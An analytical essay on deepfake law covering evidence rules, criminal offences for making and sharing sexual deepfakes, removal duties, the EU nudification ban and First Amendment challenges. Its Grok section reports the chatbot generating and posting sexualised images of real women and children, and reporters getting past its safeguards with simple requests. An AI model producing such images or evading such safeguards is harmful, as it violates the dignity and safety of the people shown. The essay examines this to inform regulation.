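Courts also have to deal with lawyers who call genuine recordings fake. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about its cars were authentic, arguing that famous people like him are often the subject of deepfakes. The judge rejected this argument because it would let any public figure avoid responsibility for what they had said, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the statements.

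The committee that drafts the American federal rules of evidence has considered a rule for disputes over whether a recording is a deepfake. A lawyer who calls a recording a deepfake would first have to give the court enough evidence for a jury to reasonably agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. The first step should prevent lawyers from casting doubt on every video just by mentioning AI. In 2025 the committee decided to keep this draft in reserve because few such disputes had reached the courts. Instead, it sought comments until February 2026 on a separate rule about the reliability of evidence that a party admits is machine-generated.

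Louisiana moved sooner, passing a law in 2025 that requires lawyers to take reasonable care to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This puts the burden on people who can question the client and ask for the original file. The law may not help much when a client lies well. Expert examination is also expensive, so a rich defendant could still wear down a poorer opponent by making her pay to prove that a real video is authentic.

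### Where the two sides' predictions differ

If Rini is right, video should gradually lose its advantage over text. Researchers could repeat the experiments by Schiff and colleagues every two years with the same scandals and denials. If false denials began to work as well against video as against text, that would strongly support her view. If video kept its advantage while deepfakes became much more common, the sceptics would have the better case.

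Fallis's claim needs a different test because it is about how much evidence recordings provide, regardless of what people think of them. Researchers could take random samples of videos that supposedly show newsworthy events and thoroughly investigate whether each one is real. If the share of fakes rose over time, that would support his claim. The sceptics would care more about whether the share also rose among videos from established news organisations. If it stayed low there and viewers learned to prefer those sources, Habgood-Coote's rules would be working.

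Passive regulation is the hardest part of Rini's theory to test, and she offers no measurements to show that people lie less because of recordings. A large experiment in Washington, DC, gives some reason to doubt it. Researchers randomly assigned body cameras to some of more than 2,000 police officers, and the results, released in 2017, showed no detectable effect on how often officers used force or how often the public complained about them. But the experiment measured conduct, and an officer who behaves no better on camera may still write a more truthful report. A more direct test of Rini's claim would compare officers' written reports with the footage, both when they knew a camera was running and when they didn't. If the reports were equally accurate in both cases, deepfakes would do less damage to honesty than she fears.

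## What the law punishes: making, sharing or supplying the tools

A company supplies the software for a sexual deepfake, someone makes the image, and others share it, keep it or watch it. Legislators have to decide which of them to punish and what prosecutors must prove. Bailie (2026) compares legislators' choices in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly. Many countries punish people who share sexual deepfakes of adults, and a smaller but growing number also punish people who make them or ask someone else to.

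These choices reflect different ideas of what is wrong with a deepfake. A law that requires proof of harm, or of intent to cause it, fits the harm-based account, while one that requires only proof that the person pictured did not consent fits the view that lack of consent is enough to make a deepfake wrong.

### Sharing and threatening to share

Countries disagree more about what the sharer must have been thinking than about whether to punish sharing. In Ireland, prosecutors must show that the sharer intended to cause harm or was reckless about causing it. The EU's directive on violence against women, which member states must put into national law by June 2027, covers sharing that is likely to cause serious harm. American federal law punishes publishing a fake of an adult only if the publisher intended harm or caused it.

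A law that always requires an intent to harm lets some people escape punishment. Among the young people who admitted to Thorn that they had made a deepfake nude, one was curious and another was acting on a dare. A 2015 law on real intimate images in England and Wales had this problem because it required an intent to cause distress. Since January 2024, prosecutors there have only had to show that the defendant intentionally shared a real or fake image without consent, and without reasonably believing that he had it. Wanting to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to get sexual gratification, makes the offence more serious and raises the maximum sentence from six months to two years.

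When someone threatens to share an image, English prosecutors don't have to prove that it exists, because the threat can terrify the victim even if it doesn't. American federal law allows up to two years in prison for threatening to publish a real image of an adult, but only 18 months for a fake one. This difference is hard to justify, because a convincing fake may frighten a blackmailer's victim just as much.

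### Making and requesting

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create an intimate image of an adult, or ask someone to create one, without the adult's consent or reasonably believing that they consent. The law applies whatever the maker's motive. The government's 2024 proposal would have required proof that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, so it would have covered the man in Öhman's example but not a teenager who made an image for a dare. Scotland has consulted on similar offences, and Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to add them to a sentencing bill.

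Laws against making deepfakes come closest to the view that making one without consent is wrong in itself. But legislators can also support these laws simply because they let police act before an image spreads. Consequences still seem to matter in England, where the maximum penalty for making an image is a quarter of the maximum for sharing one maliciously. South Korea allows up to seven years in prison for either.

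These offences cover only sexual or intimate images. This fits Benn's account better than Kirkpatrick's, because Kirkpatrick's principle also applies to non-sexual clips like the one of Will Smith eating spaghetti.

New South Wales law covers altered pictures of a real person and also pictures of a "simulated person" whom the maker means to represent a real one. It therefore covers the case that troubled both philosophers, in which a man describes his neighbour from memory until the software produces her likeness. She has the same protection as if he had used her photograph.

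### Possessing and watching

South Korea also punishes people who possess, buy, save or watch sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison. The Netherlands punishes possession with up to one year. Florida punishes possession only if the person intends to promote the image maliciously.

It is harder to explain what a viewer does wrong. He has not made anything, and if thousands have already watched the video, he adds little to the damage. Victims who say they feel that others have seen them naked do have a complaint against viewers, but Öhman's account may explain these laws best. An audience keeps the practice going even if no single viewer makes much difference. Still, three years is a long time in prison for a practice that would continue without him. He may also not know whether the woman in an adult image consented. Someone who watches child abuse material does not have that excuse,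 because a child cannot consent.

The table compares the main laws on images of adults. Separate and usually harsher laws cover images of children.

| Place | Act | What the authorities must prove | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Making or requesting | Intent to make or request the image, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | 6 months | 6 February 2026 |
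| England and Wales | Sharing | Intent to share, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | 6 months, or 2 years with a further motive | 31 January 2024 |
| South Korea | Making or distributing | That it was against the person's will; no intent to distribute needed for making | 7 years | 16 October 2024 |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | No intent to distribute needed | 3 years | 16 October 2024 |
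| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | Knowledge of the lack of consent, or recklessness about it | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the image | 3 September 2024 |
| United States (federal) | Publishing | Knowing publication without consent, and either intended or actual harm | 2 years | 19 May 2025 |
| European Union (directive) | Making and then sharing publicly | Intent, lack of consent and likely serious harm | At least 1 year, set by each country | National laws due by June 2027 |
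| European Union (AI Act) | Supplying the tools | That the system's purpose is to make such images, or that it foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards | Fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 December 2026 |

### The Take It Down Act

The American law in the table, the Take It Down Act, covers fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real image, so it excludes crude fakes, however humiliating. The harm it requires can be psychological, financial or reputational, so a victim's serious distress is enough on its own. The Act does not punish someone for making an image and keeping it to himself, though some states do. Ding and colleagues counted 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that several punish "creation" without making clear who counts as the creator. It could be the person who typed the request, the company whose software carried it out, or the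 developer of the underlying model.

Since May 2026 the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim must identify the image, state that she did not consent to its publication and sign the request. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can seek fines from platforms that don't comply. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites the day after the duty began. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) explains how victims can report a platform that misses the deadline.

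The duty helps only a victim who knows about the image. It also covers only identical copies, so she has to make another request for each new version.

The DEFIANCE Act, which Paris Hilton was still campaigning for in November, would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made, shared or solicited a sexual deepfake of them for $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, but it stalled in the House. A civil claim has a lower standard of proof than a prosecution, and a victim can bring one even if the police do nothing. But she would have to find out who made the image, and many makers are teenagers who couldn't pay the damages.

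### Grok and the responsibility of suppliers

The Senate voted during a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. In late December 2025 it became very easy to get Grok to edit photographs other people had posted. Users replied to pictures of women, and some of children, asking Grok to put them in bikinis, make their clothes transparent or change their poses. Grok posted the results publicly in the same conversation.

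The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million Grok had posted on X over 11 days. About 65 per cent were sexualised, which implies a total of roughly three million. Of the sexualised images in the sample, 101 seemed to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total, though sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The *New York Times* separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

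Later accounts describe these images in stronger terms than the estimates support. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and Euronews (2026) to millions of sexually explicit images made without consent. The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and many of these would not be illegal. It also didn't see the original photographs or the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not agreed. Even if only one in ten did, Grok would have produced about 300,000 such images in 11 days.

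Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This puts the responsibility on users, as we usually do when someone misuses a tool. But Grok carried out each request itself and published the result from its own account. xAI was more like a photo laboratory that edits whatever pictures its customers bring in and displays the results in the street. xAI could also stop the abuse for everyone at once, whereas police would have had to pursue users one at a time, many of them anonymous and abroad.

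On 9 January the company limited image requests in replies on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for anyone. However, these measures did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), which cites Politico. Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, in some cases telling it that the person would be humiliated. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests. In June, Soares reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (2026) that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

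Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. They blocked Grok within days and restored it a few weeks later, after the company promised better safeguards. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations in January. In March a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In December, more than ten months after that investigation began, Vergnolle still described it as a test of the law.

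The Digital Services Act could apply to Grok because Grok was part of X, but it does not apply to a separate nudification app, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out. Some legislators therefore regulated the tools themselves. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July to block the ban as unconstitutional (Masnick, 2026). The EU added a ban to its AI Act.

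### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that introduced the ban, distinguishes companies that provide an AI system from those that use one. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material.

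A general system such as Grok has a different purpose, so a second rule applies. The provider breaks the law if two things are true:

- such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system, without significant technical changes to it
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report

The safeguards can include removing harmful pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, blocking certain requests, checking images before the user sees them and acting on complaints. To be adequate, they must match the best current practice, be shown to prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and withstand predictable attempts to get round them. A system designed to make sexual images needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the people shown.

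The regulation doesn't specify how unlikely is sufficient. If users of a popular chatbot made ten million attempts to undress someone and the safeguards stopped 99.9 per cent of them, the chatbot would still produce 10,000 images. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Koever's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of real people, though users can get round the blocks.

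Models that anyone can download are harder to control, because the developer cannot see how people use them. Koever explains that someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from such a model becomes responsible for the modified version. This seems fair to the original developer, but regulators must then find the person who modified it, who may be anonymous.

The ban covers only realistic pictures of sexual activity or of exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts. Many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis, which were part of the scandal that led to the ban, would therefore be legal. English law is broader and also counts a picture of someone wearing only underwear as intimate. The Italian researcher Silvia Semenzin raised a related problem with Soares. The ban doesn't cover an AI-generated picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab, though it may feel to her like a serious violation.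 On de Ruiter's account, however, her own objection would count.

The ban also seems unlikely to reach ordinary users. Soares reported that it would bar users from intentionally making such images, and the text does prohibit this for "deployers". But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate would seem to fall outside that definition, so punishing him is left to national criminal law.

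National authorities enforce most of the ban, but the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them. The Commission also has enforcement powers over AI built into a very large platform. Grok fits both descriptions. National authorities handle obscure nudification sites that run on somebody else's model, but they were badly prepared. Soares reported that in June only eight member states had chosen an authority, and that most of those lacked the legal power to act. Germany has since given the job to its telecommunications regulator, which has more than 40 new posts for AI work.

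The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. Its owners might treat that as a business expense, so the power to force a site off the market probably matters more than the fine.

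That power had little immediate effect. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The other, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have closed. One day is far too soon to call the ban a failure, though. The Commission sent formal requests to Apple, Google and Meta asking what they were doing to stop the tools from spreading. This may achieve more than writing to the sites themselves, because those companies have offices in Europe and control the ways many customers find the apps.

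### Prosecutions and removals

South Korea has the most experience of enforcing a law on sexual deepfakes. Police there recorded 180 cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, the year journalists exposed large groups sharing deepfakes of classmates and colleagues on the messaging app Telegram. A tougher law took effect that October, and police recorded 1,553 cases over the following year. Publicity encourages victims to come forward and police were looking harder, so these figures are not evidence that the law failed or that it deterred anyone.

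About 80 per cent of the deepfake suspects Korean police caught in 2024 were teenagers, and some were too young for criminal punishment. Long maximum sentences may do little to deter teenagers. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. Teenagers who have never heard of anyone at their school getting into trouble for deepfakes are unlikely to care whether the maximum is five years or seven.

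Australia has had some success with civil penalties. In September 2025 a court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay 343,500 Australian dollars for posting sexual deepfakes of prominent women. The country's online safety regulator also threatened a British company whose nudification sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. The company withdrew the sites from Australia, though some of the visitors presumably found another. A regulator can therefore influence a foreign supplier, at least one it can identify.

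The best evidence on removals comes from an experiment by Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in 2024. They posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented people on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within about a day, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. American law gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints, but at the time no federal law required them to remove intimate images. The experiment was small and involved only one platform, but it suggests that a legal duty can make a large difference. Repeating it now would be a simple way to test the Take It Down Act.

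### How to tell whether the laws deter

The EU ban is a good test of the effect of restricting supply, because it began on a known date and researchers have figures from before it. In October 2026 the ten leading sites had more than 38 million visits, just over six million of them from the EU. If EU visits halve while visits from elsewhere stay the same, the ban is probably working. Some users will disguise their location to get round it, so a fall of three million in EU visits with a matching rise elsewhere would suggest that they had only changed their apparent location. Researchers would also need to track sites outside the original ten, including new ones, because users may move to them.

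Researchers could test whether laws against making deepfakes deter people by anonymously asking teenagers whether they have made one, before and after a country introduces the offence. Scotland would be a good comparison for England, because teenagers there use the same apps but Scotland had no such offence when England's began. The surveys would have to be large, because only about 2 per cent of the young Americans in Thorn's recent surveys admitted to making a deepfake nude. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from 1 per cent. Teenagers might also become less willing to admit to making deepfakes once it was a crime, which would look like deterrence. Asking the same teenagers whether anyone has made a deepfake of them would help to check this, because victims have no reason to hide the maker's crime from an anonymous survey.

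## The view that laws against deepfakes endanger free speech

A law that deters people from making sexual deepfakes may also deter them from making images that wrong nobody. Civil-liberties groups object that legislators write the laws too broadly, and that nervous companies then suppress satire, political argument and lawful pictures along with the abuse. Few of these groups defend sexual deepfakes themselves. Most of the test cases are American, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech more strongly than most other countries' laws do.

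### What the critics fear

Critics of laws against deepfakes defend some false speech because they distrust whoever would decide what is false. If the state can punish a lie about a minister, ministers will have some say in what counts as a lie. People may also keep quiet about things that are true because they are unsure of winning in court, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A satirist who would win may still keep quiet because they can't afford a lawyer.

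Satire needs to use the likeness of people who would not consent to it. In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a public figure could not collect damages for the distress, because no reasonable reader would take the parody as fact. Falwell would have had a strong case if the only test had been whether he consented.

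Politicians also write the laws that govern mockery of politicians. In 2024 the conservative commentator Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited the video when he signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). However, legislators had introduced the bill months before Kohls made the parody.

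### Strict scrutiny and the right to lie

American courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. If a town bans all loudspeakers after 10 p.m., the ban faces intermediate scrutiny, so the town only has to show that it serves a substantial aim, such as letting residents sleep, without restricting much more speech than necessary. If the town bans only loudspeakers that are used to criticise the mayor, the ban faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The town must then show that its aim is compelling and that no less restrictive law would achieve it equally well.

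*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) shows how the test works. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, a lie that Congress had made a crime. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Four of the six justices said the government could expose such liars with a public database of medal winners, which would restrict nobody's speech. The other two applied a less strict test and still found the law too broad.

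The database is a good reason not to punish Alvarez, but proving that a sexual deepfake is fake does not undo the humiliation. Counterspeech, a public answer to the lie, is a more plausible remedy for a fake campaign speech, though corrections sometimes fail to repair a reputation.

### Fabricated images of children

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children. An earlier ruling had allowed states to ban child abuse images because making them required the abuse of a child. The Court reasoned that an image made without any real child recorded no crime and had no victim. The ban could also have covered serious films in which adult actors played teenagers. The government argued that realistic fakes would make it harder to prosecute people for real images, but the Court held that the government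 could not ban lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The ruling did not protect altered pictures of identifiable children. A separate part of the law covered these, and the challengers had not contested it. The Court noted that such pictures involve the interests of real children, and appeals courts have since allowed prosecutions over them. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld a conviction over a picture that put a girl's face on an adult's body in a sex scene, finding that the law satisfied strict scrutiny.

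The law on private possession is less settled. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not punish someone for keeping obscene material at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that case to dismiss a charge against Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children. The judge let other charges proceed, including one for sending such material to a minor. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

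The factual basis of *Ashcroft* looks weaker than it did in 2002. The Court considered images that involved no child, but analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation often recognise real children in AI videos. Some developers' training data has also contained records of real abuse. A court could keep the principle in *Ashcroft* and still find that much of today's material has victims.

### Election laws in California and Minnesota

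In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, both passed in 2024. One, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove certain fakes of candidates within 72 hours of a report. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* explains that this law conflicted with the protection Section 230 gives platforms, so the ruling against it does little to settle whether such laws endanger free speech.

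The other law, AB 2839, let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" election deepfake sue over it. It exempted satire only if it was labeled, and in Kohls's case a label of the required size would have filled the screen. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the law violated the First Amendment. The judge accepted that protecting elections was a compelling aim but thought California had less restrictive ways to do it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He also objected that the law forced satirists to say something they did not want to.

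California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, lists briefs from both sides in early 2026 on its case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*. The challengers argue that AB 2655 would violate the First Amendment even if Section 230 did not block it, because platforms would remove too much content. Digital rights campaigners are divided over these laws. The free-speech group FIRE and the think tank TechFreedom supported the challengers in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), while the Electronic Privacy Information Center had defended AB 2839 in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025).

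Minnesota's election law has survived so far, but no appeals court has decided whether it is constitutional. The 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person shown and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted his Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused them an injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law. Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote for the court in *Kohls v. Ellison* that Kohls faced no credible threat of prosecution, since his video's title called it a parody. Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction.

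Kohls and Franson asked the full court to reconsider. In their petition, published by HLLI (2026), they point out that the statute's test is only how realistic a video is, with no exception for a label outside the video. The criticism is fair, because the title protects Kohls only while nobody reposts the video without it, and his lawyers cannot be sure that a future prosecutor will read the law as generously as the judges did. X also sued over the law in 2025, predicting that it would censor "wide swaths of valuable political speech", as The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025) reports.

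### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Laws on intimate images should be easier to defend, because they rarely touch political speech. A guest on MPR News (2026) made this point about Minnesota's newer law, which bans companies from offering nudification. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. Companies can be fined up to $500,000 per violation. Musk's company xAI sued five days before the law took effect, and the US Justice Department later supported the challenge, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

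The law covers any realistic image that shows an intimate part of an identifiable person when the original picture did not. Its list of intimate parts comes from Minnesota's law on sexual assault and includes the groin, the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being". xAI argues that this definition covers shirtless men and people in swimwear. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, one of xAI's examples is a picture of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers.

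The law also applies if the person shown agreed. In a post collected in Masnick and Moody's *Nudification stories*, the technology writer Mike Masnick quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who noticed that Grok would break the law by putting her in a bikini at her request. Masnick, who does not admire Musk, thinks Minnesota ignored advice from its own supreme court. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), that court applied strict scrutiny to a law against sharing real intimate images and upheld it because the legislature had limited it carefully.

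| | Intimate-image law upheld in 2020 | Nudification ban of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the person shown | Makes the image lawful to share | Makes no difference |
| State of mind | Intentional sharing | None required of the company |
| Sharing | Required | Not required |
| Body parts | Genitals, pubic area, anus, female nipple | Also groin, inner thigh, buttocks and any breast |
| Exceptions | Several, including medicine, education and the public interest | None for an image's purpose, but work that takes substantial human skill falls outside the ban |

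Minnesota's main reply is that it is regulating a tool, not speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) borrows a comparison from an earlier case, in which selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops is distinguished from reading the books. If Grok is more like a lock pick, the state argues, intermediate scrutiny should apply. This argument does not seem to settle the case, because the state identifies the banned tool by what its pictures show. A ban on cameras that can photograph police officers would restrict speech even though a camera is a tool.

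The state argues more convincingly that the alternatives are inadequate. Existing laws mostly punish people who share images, so they can be enforced only after someone finds the image and identifies the culprit. The state's lawyers compare this to putting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. xAI itself says it made more than 73,000 reports of suspected child abuse in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests, which the state treats as proof that existing laws are not enough. But the memorandum weakens its own evidence by counting Amazon's reports about its own training data as reports of AI-generated material.

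The state also says that the injury to a person's dignity happens "at the moment of nudification", and it offers the court the prevention of that injury as a compelling aim. This is close to Benn's and Kirkpatrick's view that making the image is already a wrong. Three women told legislators about a family friend who had made sexual fakes of them and dozens of others. One, six months pregnant, stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures were. Her testimony supports a law that acts before images spread, but it does not show that an image harms someone who never learns of it.

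On consent, the memorandum suggests that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one. But a woman who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction can't photograph a result that doesn't exist yet. On satire, the state says that the law covers only images realistic enough to fool people, and that anyone may use ordinary editing software to make a shirtless image of a politician. But if a skilled editor may lawfully make a realistic nude of a woman without her consent, the law protects her only from people who lack that skill.

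On 4 September the federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited nearly three months to sue, and that the public interest favoured the state. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later. Masnick objects that three months is a normal amount of time to prepare such a case, and that xAI sued before the law took effect.

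The Eighth Circuit suspended the law on 2 October while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Carmenaty, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*, 2026), so it is largely unclear which of xAI's arguments convinced the judges.

Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what a company must know before a state can hold it liable. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book if he didn't know what was in it, because he would then sell only the books he had read. An AI company can automatically check the pictures it generates, so it has less excuse than the bookseller. But no check is perfect, and a company that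 pays $500,000 for each mistake will refuse many harmless requests. The EU tests whether a company has adequate safeguards, which avoids much of this problem.

### Removal on demand

The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images gives platforms a reason to remove posts before checking whether the complaints are valid. Suppose a platform earns one cent from a post but could pay $50,000 for wrongly leaving it up. If it thinks a complaint has a one in a thousand chance of being valid, the expected penalty is 0.001 × $50,000 = $50, or 5,000 times what the post earns. Paying someone a few dollars to check the complaint would also cost more than deleting the post.

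Copyright law shows how a system of removal requests can go wrong. A 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined such requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 per cent targeted the wrong material, and nearly 30 per cent were of questionable validity. Some people abuse the system deliberately. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at the Lumen database of removal requests, described more than 30,000 notices that used backdated copies of news articles to claim copyright over the originals and get them removed from search results.

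Copyright law at least lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. The Take It Down Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal and has no special penalty for false requests. In March 2025 Donald Trump told Congress that he would use the bill himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". He may have been joking, but a public figure could try it. That July the cartoon series *South Park* broadcast a realistic deepfake of Trump walking naked through a desert. The Act's criminal offence excludes matters of public concern, which should protect the programme, but the removal duty has no such exception.

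None of this shows that people are abusing the Act. Copyright owners send millions of automated notices to protect their income, while a victim must identify particular intimate images of herself. Delay also harms victims, and the Michigan researchers found that X ignored their reports of non-consensual nudity for three weeks. A fairer procedure would hide a disputed image immediately, let the person who posted it reply, and penalise anyone who knowingly lied in a complaint.

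### Whether deepfakes silence people too

In their 2019 article *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, the legal scholars Mary Anne Franks and Ari Ezra Waldman reject the assumption that leaving deepfakes unregulated protects free speech. They argue that deepfakes themselves drive people, especially women, out of public discussion. A woman who stops writing because strangers keep sending her sexual fakes of herself is silenced as surely as if an official had censored her. Telling her to answer with more speech does not solve the problem, because the abuse is what made speaking dangerous.

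Rana Ayyub's self-censorship supports Franks and Waldman's argument, though nobody knows how many other women deepfakes silence. The First Amendment, however, restrains governments and not private abusers, so their argument works better as a reason why the state's aim is compelling. A court could then weigh the speech that a law prevents against the speech it makes possible.

Their reply is most convincing for private citizens and for sexual images. A senator mocked in a campaign ad still has staff and can reply publicly, and if mockery counted as silencing, politicians could use the argument against their critics. Franks does not support every law against deepfakes. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the campaign group she leads, wanted Congress to make publishing intimate fakes a crime but had serious reservations about the removal duty.

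### Whether a narrow law meets the objections

A legislature could limit its ban to realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people who have not consented, and punish only those who know there was no consent or recklessly ignore its absence. This would answer most of the objections to Minnesota's ban. It would allow Tewson's bikini picture and depictions of the governors wrestling, and it would leave nearly all political argument unrestricted. Counterspeech is a poor alternative for these sexual images, so a law against sharing them has a good chance of passing strict scrutiny.

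*Casillas* does not guarantee that, however. The law in that case protected private facts, and a nudified holiday snapshot reveals none. A state defending a deepfake law would instead need to rely on the humiliation, the forgery or the lack of consent. Realistic nude satire would also remain a problem. An exception for matters of public concern would protect *South Park*, but people might then call any sexual fake of a female minister satire. Courts could limit the exception to images that make a recognisable point about the person's public conduct. This would prevent some satirists from using realistic fakes, but they could still make the same jokes in drawings.

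It is harder under American law to justify punishing people who make such images but show them to nobody. The state would have to persuade judges that making the image is itself an injury, and even philosophers disagree about that. The reasoning in Anderegg's case also suggests that some judges will be reluctant to punish people for what they keep at home. A narrow definition would not prevent false removal requests either, because those depend on the removal procedure.

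Election deepfake laws are harder to write than laws on sexual images, which depend mainly on consent. That test is nearly useless in politics because hardly any politician consents to ridicule. A legislature has to rely on deception instead, but viewers differ in what deceives them, and a label that protects those most easily fooled can ruin the joke for everyone else. The state also has to show that the restriction is necessary, but there is no good evidence that a deepfake has changed who won an election.

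A law could target fakes that mislead people about how to vote, such as the New Hampshire calls with Joe Biden's cloned voice. In 2018 the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. But such a law would still need careful drafting. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Stras (2026), sided with Minnesotans who wanted to say that certain felons cannot vote. State law says they can, but the group believed that the state constitution supported its claim. A rule against faking an official announcement of the wrong polling day would avoid that problem, because people can argue about the law without impersonating an election official.

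### Rulings and data that would settle the dispute

A challenge to a narrow law would produce the most informative ruling. If the Eighth Circuit strikes down Minnesota's ban because it doesn't take consent into account, other states can fix theirs by changing a few words. If the court decides that generating an image cannot be an offence until someone shares it, laws against making deepfakes would be vulnerable to challenge throughout the circuit. A decision about what companies must know would affect the companies that supply the tools but not the people who use them. In California's appeal, a ruling based only on Section 230 would leave the free-speech question open.

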